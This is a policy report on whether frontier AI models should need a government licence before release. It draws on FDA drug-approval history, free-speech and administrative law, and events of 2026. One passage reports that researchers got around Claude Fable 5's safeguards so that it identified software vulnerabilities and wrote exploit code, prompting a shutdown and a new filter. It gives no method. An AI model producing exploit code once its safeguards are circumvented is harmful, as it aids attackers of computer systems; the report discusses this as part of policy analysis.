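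- **Outputs.** A person who uses a model to write something is still speaking, and other people have a right to read it. The First Amendment probably protects the text, though not the model as a speaker in its own right.

The second answer is the least certain. It relies on the case of Daniel Bernstein, who needed a government licence to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. A federal court ruled in 1996 that his source code, the version people can read, was speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999 and struck down the licensing rule, but the appeals court later withdrew the opinion, so it is not binding. Mark and Scher read the panel as denying protection to object code, the version that only machines read, and compare parameters to it. But the panel expressly did not decide whether object code was protected. Researchers also publish parameters for others to study, which makes parameters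 look more like communication than Mark and Scher allow.

Even if a model's parameters are not speech, refusing the model a licence would keep people from writing with it and reading its answers. Mark and Scher therefore advise legislators to assume strong free-speech protection.

The government can rarely justify an outright ban on publication. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, it failed to stop *The New York Times* from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. The test from that case requires the government to prove that publication will "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In 1979 a federal judge did stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

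A licensing system faces an easier test because it doesn't forbid the speech outright. Mark and Scher take four safeguards from earlier cases, including *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state's film censorship system. The table compares these safeguards with the drug law.

| Safeguard | The 1962 drug law | A licence for AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Clear standards for approval | Six grounds for refusal and a defined standard of evidence | Difficult, because experts have not agreed on tests |
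| A prompt decision | 180 days, with no approval if the FDA is late | Probably a much shorter limit, with some remedy for delay |
| Review by a court | An appeal within sixty days | Easy to copy |
| The government must justify a refusal | The company must prove that its drug is safe and effective | The reverse of the drug law |

The last row is a serious problem for anyone who wants to copy the 1962 law. Mark and Scher describe approval regulation as a system in which companies must demonstrate safety, yet their fourth safeguard puts the burden on the government. They don't fully explain how a law could do both. If a developer's tests left real doubt about whether a model could help make a pathogen, a regulator following the drug law would refuse approval, but under the fourth safeguard that doubt might not be sufficient grounds to refuse.

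The second safeguard would weaken the law further, because a court is unlikely to let the government block speech indefinitely by not deciding, as the FDA can block drugs. A licensing law with all four safeguards might therefore look more like the 1938 Act, with its automatic clearance.

Part of the drug model could survive if Congress required developers to run specified tests, hand over the results and wait a short, fixed time before release. The government would have to justify any refusal, but it could use the developer's evidence, which the developer would still pay to produce.

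A court might also decide that the safeguards are unnecessary because the law is "content-neutral", meaning that it does not single out topics or opinions. In 2002 the Supreme Court took this view of permits for events in Chicago's parks. Lower courts have upheld rules on software for making untraceable guns because the government had a good reason to regulate what the software does. A licence that depended on whether a model could break into computer networks might count as content-neutral. A rule about biological weapons would be harder to defend as neutral, since it would probably require the model to withhold text on a particular subject.

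The government would then have to show that its rule is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest, and it rarely succeeds. Mark and Scher's best example is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Supreme Court upheld a ban on "material support" for terrorist groups, even in the form of training in peaceful conflict resolution, and did not require proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher expect the comparison to persuade courts when the risk is biological weapons, but concede that some judges may find loss of control over AI too abstract.

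So under their argument, a licensing requirement that covers a few well-documented dangers has a reasonable chance in court, but a law that makes developers prove a model safe in general has much less support. Developers might also claim that they were entitled to a licence once they had spent heavily on training. Mark and Scher recommend that the law specify exactly when any such entitlement begins.

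### What Congress can hand to an agency

Congress itself would have to create the licence. Under the "major questions" doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it can decide matters of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court relied on this doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to rule that the Environmental Protection Agency could not use its general authority over power-station emissions to move the country away from coal. Mark and Scher have no doubt that the doctrine would apply to AI, which attracted more than $100 billion of private investment in 2024.

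No existing law seems clear enough to support premarket licensing of AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, can set voluntary standards but not enforce them. President Biden based his 2023 executive order on AI on the Defense Production Act, which Congress wrote mainly to secure supplies for national defence. A president might be able to use that law to demand information about large training runs, but probably not to stop a model's release.

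Even a clear statute would leave some terms for the agency to define, as the 1962 law did with "well-controlled". From 1984, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now interpret the law themselves, although they may still find the agency's reasoning persuasive.

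Under *Loper Bright*, courts would not have to defer to an AI agency's interpretation of statutory words such as "frontier" or "severe". But Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion, and courts still generally defer to its findings of fact. If the statute let the agency set the tests, a judge would mainly ask whether it had explained its choice and applied the tests consistently.

Making the rules could take longer than defending them. White House review of an important draft rule can take 90 days, public comment another 30 to 60, and review of the final text 90 more, for a total of up to 240 days before counting the time to write the rule or answer the comments. If the agency wants to send the same questions to ten or more companies, it also needs approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Mark and Scher list steps for this that take about 208 days, followed by a final review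 of up to 60 days. By METR's measure, the length of tasks that AI systems complete can double in four months, so a rule might describe models two doublings out of date when it took effect.

Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the agency from most of these steps. Skipping steps has precedent, since agencies issued about a third of their rules without advance notice, according to a 2012 government survey. But courts read the existing emergency exception narrowly. One blocked the federal mask requirement on public transport during the COVID-19 pandemic, partly because officials had misused the exception.

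A broad exemption from public comment would deny small developers and outside scientists a chance to object to a rule that a large company helped to write. It would also deprive courts of a written record that helps them spot a political motive. Congress could let the agency update its technical tests quickly but require full public comment before it adds a new ground for refusing a licence.

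## What wrong and slow decisions cost

The 1962 law suddenly raised the standard of proof for the whole drug industry. Economists have therefore used it for half a century to study how many good drugs strict licensing keeps out or delays, and whether the protection is worth the loss.

### Peltzman's estimate

Drug companies introduced an average of about 42 new chemical entities (drugs with an active molecule new to the market) a year in the United States from 1951 to 1962, and about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the Chicago-school economist Sam Peltzman tried to work out how much of this fall the law had caused and whether patients were better off for it.

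Peltzman assumed that companies develop drugs in response to demand, so his model predicted the number of new compounds from earlier changes in measures such as prescriptions filled outside hospitals and spending on doctors' services. He fitted it to data from 1948 to 1962, then used it to estimate how many compounds would have appeared in later years without the law. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, puts that estimate at 41 a year, compared with the actual 16. Peltzman therefore blamed the law for the loss of 25 new drugs a year, or about 60%. He also found that American drug introductions had fallen by 54% relative to British ones. According to the magazine Reason, he cited evidence that the law had added at least two years to drug development.

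The fall would have been good news if the missing drugs were useless. To find out whether they were, Peltzman used consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to a buyer and what the buyer pays. Suppose a bottle of tablets costs $10. A patient for whom it is worth $14 gains $4. If an advertisement persuades his doctor that it is worth $14 when it is worth only $7, the patient loses $3.

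Nobody can observe a drug's real value directly, so Peltzman compared demand for new drugs soon after launch with demand four years later. If false claims had misled doctors, demand should have dropped as they learned the truth. Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), reports that Peltzman found little difference and concluded that doctors had wasted little money on ineffective drugs before 1962. The pattern was much the same for drugs introduced after 1962, so there was no sign that the law had improved them.

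Peltzman's annual figures were roughly as follows:

| Effect of the law | Gain or loss to consumers |
|---|---|
| Less spending on ineffective drugs | Gain of $100 million |
| Fewer new drugs and less information about them | Loss of $300–400 million |
| Less competition, and so higher prices for existing drugs | Loss of $50 million |
| Net effect | Loss of $250–350 million |

Peltzman compared the net loss from the amendments to a 5 to 10% tax on consumers' spending on prescription drugs. He also made a much rougher estimate for safety, which *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (Gieringer 1985) reports as another $200 million lost through delays to especially useful drugs and less than $50 million gained from fewer injuries. Peltzman thought Congress should repeal the amendments.

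### Did doctors learn which drugs worked?

Peltzman's finding that little was wasted on ineffective drugs depends on doctors learning from experience which drugs work. Seidman points out that they generally can't learn much without large controlled trials. If doctors keep believing that a useless drug works, demand for it stays high and Peltzman's method counts it as a good drug. Gieringer, who shared Peltzman's dislike of the law, also doubted that sales were a good measure of a drug's benefit to health, because worthless patent medicines had often made fortunes.

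It is also unclear whether the lower demand for new drugs after 1962 was a loss. Peltzman counted it as one and blamed it on the law's limits on manufacturers' claims. But a doctor who prescribes less of a drug after reading a more honest advertisement may be making a better decision.

Peltzman also looked at ratings of drugs by hospitals, by panels advising state welfare agencies and by the American Medical Association. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas report in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978) that these experts considered fewer than 10% of new compounds ineffective, both before and after 1962. Almost a third of products failed the government's review of older drugs, but that review also covered combinations of existing drugs, and failing it meant only a lack of good evidence. It is quite possible that most new molecules did some good and that many products on pharmacy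 shelves had labels claiming more than the evidence supported.

### Other explanations for the fall

Grabowski and colleagues identify a more basic problem with the figure of 25 lost drugs. Peltzman attributed the whole gap between his forecast and the actual number of new drugs to the law, so his estimate includes the effects of anything else that changed in the early 1960s.

The number of new drugs had started to fall before the law took effect, as the FDA told a Senate hearing in 1973. Peltzman knew this but argued that the relationship between demand and new drugs had changed in 1962, a claim the FDA did not address. However, Gieringer notes a similar decline abroad. Testing also seems to have been getting more demanding already, judging by one company's paperwork. Seidman reports that Parke-Davis submitted 430 pages for a new drug in 1958 and 12,370 for a contraceptive in 1962, the year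 before the FDA issued its new rules on trials. By 1968, an anaesthetic required about 72,000 pages.

Thalidomide itself probably made companies and doctors more cautious. The economist Stanley Lebergott told the Senate that companies would have tried fewer adventurous drugs even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". An Eli Lilly executive said that toxicology had become more sophisticated, and that companies would have run many of the new tests anyway to avoid lawsuits.

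The FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, thought that researchers had already made the easy discoveries. By the 1970s doctors had antibiotics, tranquillisers and drugs for high blood pressure, and a new compound was less likely to improve on them. In 1972 the economist Martin Baily had tried to separate the effect of this depletion from that of regulation. Using data up to 1969, he found that both had made new drugs more expensive to develop. When Grabowski and colleagues added five more years of data, the effect of depletion almost vanished, while that of regulation remained strong. This doesn't disprove Schmidt's explanation, because Baily's measure of depletion was simply the number of drugs introduced in earlier years.

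The FDA also argued that the count of new compounds was misleading, because the number of important ones had stayed about the same for 22 years. Peltzman replied that an unpublished version of the agency's own list showed a significant decline. Sales data gave each side some support. Compounds introduced between 1957 and 1961 made up 20% of prescription-drug sales at the end of that period, compared with only 5.5% for those introduced between 1967 and 1971. Over the same years, average annual sales per new compound rose from $1.7 million to $3.2 million. The drugs that never reached the market were therefore probably less valuable than those that did, but the total loss was too large to consist only of trivial products.

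### Britain and the drug lag

Comparing the United States with Britain helps separate the law's effects from those of other factors. After thalidomide, Britain introduced safety reviews before sale in 1963 but did not require proof of efficacy until 1971. British companies faced the same scientific difficulties as American ones, and British doctors had at least as much reason to be cautious, since thalidomide had been sold there.

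Grabowski and colleagues compared how many new compounds each country's industry discovered and introduced per million inflation-adjusted dollars of research, allowing about five years for the research to produce a drug.

| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

By the late 1960s, research productivity had fallen almost sixfold in the United States and almost threefold in Britain. The American decline was about twice as large, which suggests that something specific to America had roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. When Britain tightened its own rules in the early 1970s, British productivity fell by more than half, while American productivity fell by only a quarter.

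They then assumed that, without the 1962 law, American productivity would have declined as fast as Britain's, by about 15% a year. They attributed the rest of the drop to the law and estimated that it had multiplied the average cost of a new drug by 2.3, though other versions of the calculation gave figures as low as 1.8. They chose assumptions that would understate the law's effect, for example by treating none of Britain's decline as the result of regulation. The main weakness is that they had only two years of British data from before the American law.

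The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the drugs introduced in Britain and the United States between 1962 and 1971 and found that the United States lagged well behind, a delay that critics called the "drug lag". He examined the medical evidence on the drugs available only in Britain and concluded that most of them should have been on sale in America too. Many American doctors had never heard of these drugs, which British doctors considered important. Wardell thought that new drugs had caused few extra injuries in Britain, and that the United States had "lost more than it has gained" from its caution.

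The lag was partly due to how the FDA applied the law. Seidman describes an official who could block heart drugs and believed there were already enough of them. The agency approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972. In 1973 it told the Senate that Americans were not missing any valuable drug known to be safe and effective. That was almost true by definition, because the FDA decided which drugs were known to be safe and effective. A year later Richard Crout, who ran its drugs bureau, withdrew the claim and said some foreign drugs offered real gains. A government audit later found that approval was 6 to 18 months faster in four of the five foreign countries it examined.

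One of the drugs critics wanted was practolol, a heart drug that some asthma patients could take if they could not tolerate propranolol, the alternative available in the United States. After its introduction in Britain, practolol turned out to cause serious side effects, including eye damage. The American delay kept a useful drug from some patients but also spared others an injury that neither side in the debate had foreseen.

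### The victims of delay

Marginal Revolution's *Peltzman Revisited* (2023) describes people who die waiting for a good drug as an "invisible graveyard". Gieringer tried to count them by assuming that delaying a drug that saves 1,000 lives a year causes 1,000 deaths for each year of delay. He used death rates and conversations with medical experts to estimate that new drugs had reduced annual deaths from a group of diseases, mainly stroke and high blood pressure, by 33 to 68 per 100,000 people between 1960 and 1977. In a population of about 200 million, delaying all that progress by one year would have caused roughly 66,000 to 136,000 additional deaths over the whole period.

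Those figures are rough and the delay in the calculation is hypothetical, but they show that delaying widely used medicines can kill more people than a notorious drug accident. Oraflex, an arthritis drug that the FDA approved quickly in 1982, had 72 known victims in Britain and America before its withdrawal, while thalidomide injured more than 10,000 children.

Congress continued to pay more attention to drug accidents than to delays, as it had in 1962. Schmidt said the FDA could find no congressional hearing into its failure to approve a drug, but that hearings criticising its approvals were too frequent to count. When Peltzman testified in 1973, Senator Gaylord Nelson demanded that he name "just one significant drug entity" that Americans were missing. Peltzman said that he was not a pharmacologist, and that his estimate included drugs the law had kept anyone from developing. Nelson told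 him he had no case. The AIDS epidemic was an exception, because people with the disease knew which experimental drugs they wanted. In 1988 more than 1,000 patients and activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters.

### Mulligan's reassessment

Casey Mulligan returned to Peltzman's argument using two recent cases. The first was generic drugs, which are copies of medicines the FDA has already found effective, so slower approval protects patients from little except poor manufacturing. Between May 2017 and April 2019, after Congress and a new commissioner made competition a priority, the FDA approved 73 generic applications a month, up from 54 in the previous two years. Mulligan estimated that the growth in generic competition from 2012 to 2020 produced a net gain of about 1% of what brand-name drugs earned before their patents expired, after allowing for weaker incentives to invent new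 drugs.

The second case was COVID-19 vaccines, for which Mulligan calculated the cost of a six-month delay. At 500,000 American deaths a year, a vaccine that prevented 90% of them would have saved 225,000 lives in six months. He valued each life at $2.1 million, a low figure because most victims were old or ill, so the lost lives came to $0.47 trillion. Including the damage to the economy raised the cost to between $0.7 trillion and $2 trillion.

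Mulligan also pointed out that people who can't get an approved product turn to substitutes. While the vaccines were unavailable, schools closed and patients skipped medical appointments, and nobody had to prove that those measures were safe or effective. When the maker of the painkiller OxyContin replaced it with a version that was harder to abuse, many users moved to heroin and illegal fentanyl. A regulator should therefore compare a product with the substitutes people will use without it.

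Mulligan (2022) repeated the case in the *Journal of Law and Economics*, but neither version re-estimates the effect of the 1962 law on new drugs. The generics had already been proven effective, and the vaccine figure is the cost of a hypothetical delay. The FDA authorised the first COVID-19 vaccine in December 2020, after large controlled trials and eleven months after Moderna settled on the design of its own vaccine. The pandemic is strong evidence that delay can be very expensive, and also that a regulator can require good evidence and still decide quickly when officials and companies put in enough money and effort.

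### What survives of Peltzman's case

The 1962 law almost certainly made new drugs more expensive and slower to reach Americans. The British comparison supports this even on assumptions that favour the law. Gieringer also cites a separate study by Steven Wiggins that used only 1970s data and found a 60% reduction in new drugs. The evidence that the cost per drug doubled is stronger than the evidence for Peltzman's claim that the law explained the whole fall in new drugs from 41 to 16, because the British comparison controls for some of the other causes.

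His estimate of a 5 to 10% net loss is much less secure. It requires putting a dollar value on drugs that never reached the market, and it treats doctors' purchases as evidence of which drugs worked. It also leaves out much of the long-term value of controlled trials, whose results guide doctors' use of a drug for decades after its approval. An economist on a federal review panel in the 1970s concluded that the available evidence was not enough to judge the law's overall effect on consumers. Carpenter and Ezell take no position on whether drug approval is efficient.

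Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes an article in which Hooper and Henderson say that the efficacy rule caused deaths because it led to fewer useful drugs. The rule probably did cause some deaths, but it doesn't follow that every part of the law did. The estimates cover the efficacy rule, the control of trials and the end of automatic clearance together, and nobody has cleanly separated their effects. Wardell, who documented the drug lag, wanted to keep regulation but release drugs earlier to doctors who could monitor their patients closely.

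### How sure should a regulator be?

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a probability *p* that a product is safe. If it is safe, approval brings a benefit *B*, and if it isn't, approval causes a harm *H*. Refusal brings neither. On average, approval does more good than harm if

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*

which is the same as

*p* > *H*/(*B* + *H*)

Suppose, for illustration, that *B* is 1 and *H* is 9. The threshold is then 9/10, so the regulator should approve a product only if it is at least 90% sure that the product is safe. If 100 products each have an 85% chance of being safe, it would reject them all, including about 85 safe ones and 15 unsafe ones. Approving them all would have brought about 85 units of benefit but done about 135 units of harm. A regulator can therefore be right to reject each product even when most of the products it rejects are safe.

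A developer that gets the whole benefit but bears only a tenth of the harm would count the harm as 0.9 instead of 9. Its threshold is 0.9/1.9, or about 0.47. If it thinks there is a 60% chance that a model is safe, it expects a gain of 0.24 from release, while society as a whole expects a loss of 3. A licence is most useful when the probability of safety is between 0.47 and 0.90, because a self-interested developer would then release a model that the public would be better off without. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* similarly concludes that, for superintelligent systems, a risk of a few per cent might be a reasonable gamble for humanity, but selfish actors would accept more.

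But developers rarely get the whole benefit of what they make. Mulligan's model of the drug market suggests that a drug's inventor captures about a quarter of its value to society. Officials have skewed incentives too, since they get much of the blame for a disaster and little credit for a useful product.

| Who decides | Share of the benefit | Share of the harm | How sure they must be |
|---|---|---|---|
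| Someone who counts everything | All | All | 90% |
| A developer | All | A tenth | 47% |
| A developer | A quarter | A tenth | 78% |
| A developer | A tenth | A tenth | 90% |
| A cautious official | A tenth | All | 99% |

Licensing moves the decision from a developer who may be too willing to take the risk to a regulator who may be too cautious. Whether that is an improvement depends on how far each one's threshold for taking the risk is from 90%.

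The regulator can also delay the product to run more tests. Suppose the tests would detect a dangerous product half the time and never reject a safe one, and the product is 95% likely to be safe. Testing then avoids an average of 0.05 × 0.5 × 9, or 0.225, units of harm. If the delay loses a tenth of the product's benefit, it loses an average of 0.095 units, so the tests are worth the wait, but if it loses half, the average loss is 0.475 units and immediate release is better.

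### What a delay to AI would cost

In 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was considering releasing advanced models only once they were "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug". The White House soon softened his statement. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a sequel to the 2023 article by Thierer and Chilson for the R Street Institute, applied the history of the drug lag to his idea. Its main example is propranolol, which the FDA approved in 1968, three years after European patients could get it, and did not approve for high blood pressure until much later. (The later delay probably did less damage than the earlier one, since doctors could already prescribe the drug off-label.)

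The article argues that delaying an AI model could be worse than delaying a medicine. A medicine usually treats one disease, but a single model might help doctors read scans, chemists find drugs and companies fix weaknesses in their networks. It says drugs take 10 to 15 years to develop, while AI models often last only 10 to 15 months. A six-month review would take up about half of such a model's life, making this the case described above, where waiting for the tests does more harm than good.

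This probably overstates the loss, because customers would keep using the previous model during the review and would lose only the improvement. That loss might be small for someone who drafts letters, but large for a security team whose attackers already have something better. A regulator could reduce it by letting selected hospitals or security teams use the new model during the review, and the article itself supports early access for defenders.

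Critics worry that licensing favours large companies. The history of drug regulation gives this some support, since large firms' advantage over small ones in developing new compounds grew after 1962. An AI licensing law limited to frontier models would not apply to most small firms.

The argument about foreign rivals is harder to answer. If a comparable foreign model, perhaps an open-weight one, becomes available soon after an American refusal, the refusal prevents only part of the harm. If it prevents a third, *H* falls from 9 to 3 in the calculation, and the threshold drops from 90% to 75%. Mulligan's point about substitutes weakens the case for refusal further, because some users would move to a foreign model with weaker safeguards than the refused one. But those users would also get some of the benefit from the foreign model, so they would lose less from the refusal.

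### People who never chose the risk

Supporters of licensing answer that the people who bear a drug's risks are generally the people it might help. A patient with a painful disease can learn about the side effects and decide to accept them. If a terrorist uses an AI model to help start an epidemic, the people who die may never have used the model, and nobody asked for their consent.

This difference undermines one of the best alternatives to drug licensing. Gieringer proposed letting every drug be sold with clear warnings so that patients could decide for themselves, because people differ in how much risk they will accept. That is a serious proposal for an arthritis drug, but it doesn't work for a model that could help make a pathogen, because warning the customer doesn't protect the victims. Peltzman's method would also fail here, because it measured a drug's value by what its buyers would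 pay, and buyers of an AI model have little reason to pay less for one that endangers strangers.

Drugs and AI differ only partly in whether the people affected have consented. Thalidomide's worst victims were children, who could not have consented. AI also benefits people who never use it, such as a patient whose medicine a model helped to discover, and they did not consent to a delay. Supporters of licensing therefore also need the moral claim that exposing someone to a new danger requires more justification than failing to provide a new benefit. Many people accept this claim, but an economist who only counts lives saved and lost would not.

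Under either view, it matters whether a mistake can be reversed. A regulator that wrongly delays a model can approve it later, although it can't bring back anyone who died in the meantime. A wrongly approved model might do irreversible damage. Carpenter and Ezell warn that regulating lightly and learning from experience may therefore fail for the most severe risks. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends a larger margin of safety for harms that are more serious and harder to reverse.

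In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes an unusually strong case for accepting the risk of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He compares it to dangerous surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, because everyone now alive will eventually die and superintelligence might cure ageing. In one version of his model, people who would otherwise live about 40 more years could expect 1,400 if superintelligence went well. Launching it would raise the average number of years lived as long as the chance of survival was above 40/1,400, or about 3%. By that measure, a risk of up to about 97% of killing everyone would be acceptable.

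The same arithmetic would justify killing 97% of people to give the other 3% very long lives, which few would accept. A patient also chooses his own surgery, whereas a few companies or governments would make this choice for everybody. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says it leaves out other important considerations, including how best to reduce the risk to humanity's long-term survival. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the paper's support for faster AI development "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Even so, under many of his assumptions, Bostrom favours a short pause between building such a system and fully deploying it, roughly where a release licence would apply.

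### Which facts would tip the balance

The size of the harm relative to the benefit matters most. If *B* stays at 1 and *H* falls to 1, a regulator needs to be only 50% sure that a model is safe. If *H* rises to 99, it needs to be 99% sure. Evidence that a model gives a novice real help with a biological weapon would therefore justify a much stricter standard than evidence that it sometimes gives bad tax advice. AI Now Institute's *What Does the FDA Do* similarly suggests that regulators could match the rigour of a review to the setting where people will use a system.

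Officials would also have to state how much risk is acceptable. Aviation regulators use a target failure rate of one in a billion for the most serious faults. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) found that no major jurisdiction had set a comparable figure for high-risk AI, and noted that there is often no accident record to derive one from. Without a figure, each reviewer would apply their own threshold, and the drug lag suggests that some would be very strict.

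Better tests would strengthen the case for licensing more than longer tests would. In the earlier example, a delay that lost a tenth of the benefit was worthwhile because the tests had a 50% chance of detecting a dangerous product. If they had only a 10% chance, testing would prevent 0.045 units of harm but lose 0.095 units of benefit, and the regulator would do better to skip it. A regulator could estimate the detection rate by giving its testers a mix of harmless models and models with known dangerous abilities, then counting how many of the dangerous ones they catch.

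The kind of trial that could show a model's benefits could also measure the harm done by delaying its release. If hospitals or security teams with several months' early access did little better than those without it, critics would have a weak case against a six-month review. If early access prevented many deaths or intrusions, the regulator would need either much faster tests or strong evidence of danger before it made everyone wait.

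## Review without a licence: voluntary testing, audits and transparency laws

In early December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union required a developer to get official approval before releasing a frontier model. Both had looser forms of review, as did several American states. Useful points of comparison with a licence are whether a developer must test its model, who sees the results, whether anyone can stop a release, and what happens to a developer that refuses to cooperate.

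### The executive order of June 2026

According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), the executive order that officials were drafting in May 2026 would have let developers volunteer their models for government review before release. This was much milder than the licence Kevin Hassett seemed to be announcing that month when he said that models should be proven safe "just like an FDA drug".

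The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony on 21 May, then cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. President Trump said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, had phoned him that morning, reportedly to pass on the industry's worry that a voluntary system could become a licensing requirement. Some of Trump's other allies wanted more regulation, and days earlier Steve Bannon and more than 60 others had urged him to make testing mandatory.

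Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. The draft had reportedly asked for access to models up to 90 days before release, and the final version cut this to 30, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). Neil Chilson had pointed out that companies released six models in one recent three-month period. At that rate, officials would have about six reviews under way at once if each took the full 90 days, but only about two if each took 30.

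The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to develop classified tests of how well models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" to receive it early. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the public may have to wait longer. The tests cover hacking but not biological weapons, one of the main dangers that licensing proposals are meant to address.

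Section 3(c) adds that nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This prevents officials from basing a licence on the order, but another section preserves agencies' powers under existing laws. A developer also couldn't sue to enforce this provision, because the order gives nobody any enforceable rights. Arnold & Porter noted that the order doesn't specify what would happen to a developer that declined to take part.

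### Claude Fable and GPT-5.6

Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it to defend computer systems.

Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to both models. The order was an export control, which normally keeps sensitive technology from leaving the country, but it also covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal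 evidence.

The cause turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that older and weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight other models Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Anthropic wanted Fable back on sale, so it had an interest in this finding. If it is right, shutting off Fable did little to protect anyone, because an attacker could have used another model.

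Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, although it also blocks more harmless requests. The company promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for research. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

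OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 during the same weeks. Two White House offices asked it to start with a small group of government-approved partners, and Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request to an American AI company before a launch. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) confirms that the company limited its 26 June launch at the government's request. OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer networks. OpenAI's assessment was that the model had not reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking. After further government testing, OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

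### The unpublished framework

The June order gave agencies sixty days to design the voluntary system. Officials finished on time and previewed it to companies on 4 August, but they did not publish it. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. In September a source told Axios that the definition amounted to the government saying "you know what I mean", and sources still did not know who in the government would review the models (*Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, 2026).

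A company therefore has to ask officials whether the framework covers its model. That is easier for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which commented on a draft, than for the smaller developers that Fortune (2026) found were unhappy about the secrecy. Officials can reasonably argue for keeping the hacking tests secret, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them. It is less clear why they would need to hide the procedure, the deadlines or the rules for choosing trusted partners.

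The framework also exempts open-weight models, though Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies in August they might extend it to cover them. The exemption makes some political sense, because Chinese developers release the strongest open-weight models and have little reason to please the US government. But it leaves out the only kind of release that, unlike Fable's, cannot be withdrawn.

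Testing under the framework is voluntary, and officials and selected partners see what the developer shares. The framework provides no power to stop a release and states no penalty for not taking part. A source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) says companies take part to remain in the government's "good graces". The framework serves two of licensing's aims by giving officials evidence they wouldn't otherwise have and giving defenders time to repair their systems. It does little for public trust, because a hospital or a bank can't find out whether a reviewed model passed any tests, or which ones.

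### A licence in disguise?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes FDA-style approval for AI, says the government has created "a licensing system in disguise", with fewer safeguards than the FDA's. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that a White House official gave the opposite account after GPT-5.6 was cleared for release. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, and decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

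The sequence of events partly supports the White House. Anthropic released Fable without waiting for approval, and the government stepped in three days later, so this was a recall. OpenAI's announcement describes a request. No rule required other developers to apply for anything, and both models would have been on sale if officials had done nothing.

But other officials and executives talked about permission. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to Cyber Security News (2026). OpenAI received its request within two weeks of a competitor losing its main new product overnight. It could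 legally have refused, but it had good reason to wonder about the consequences.

In practice, the government decided when most customers could use these two models. Licensing gives a government that power, but this was not a licensing system, because the government acted case by case and never required every developer to get approval. The White House official also overstated the June order's effect by saying that it bars mandatory licensing, which the order only declines to authorise.

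Cato has a stronger case about safeguards. Fable was already on sale, so the closest comparison in drug law is an emergency suspension, which only the health secretary can order and which entitles the company to a prompt hearing. Anthropic got a letter without specifics and then negotiated. A drug company can also appeal to a court, but Anthropic would have struggled to do so because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law on export controls, exempts decisions made under it from most ordinary judicial review.

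Cato's warning that companies will face retaliation if they don't submit to the tests fits the facts less well. Anthropic says it worked with the American and British governments to test Fable's safeguards before the launch. Even with that cooperation, it had no assurance that it could keep Fable on sale. An approved drug has more protection, because the FDA can withdraw it only on grounds set out in the law.

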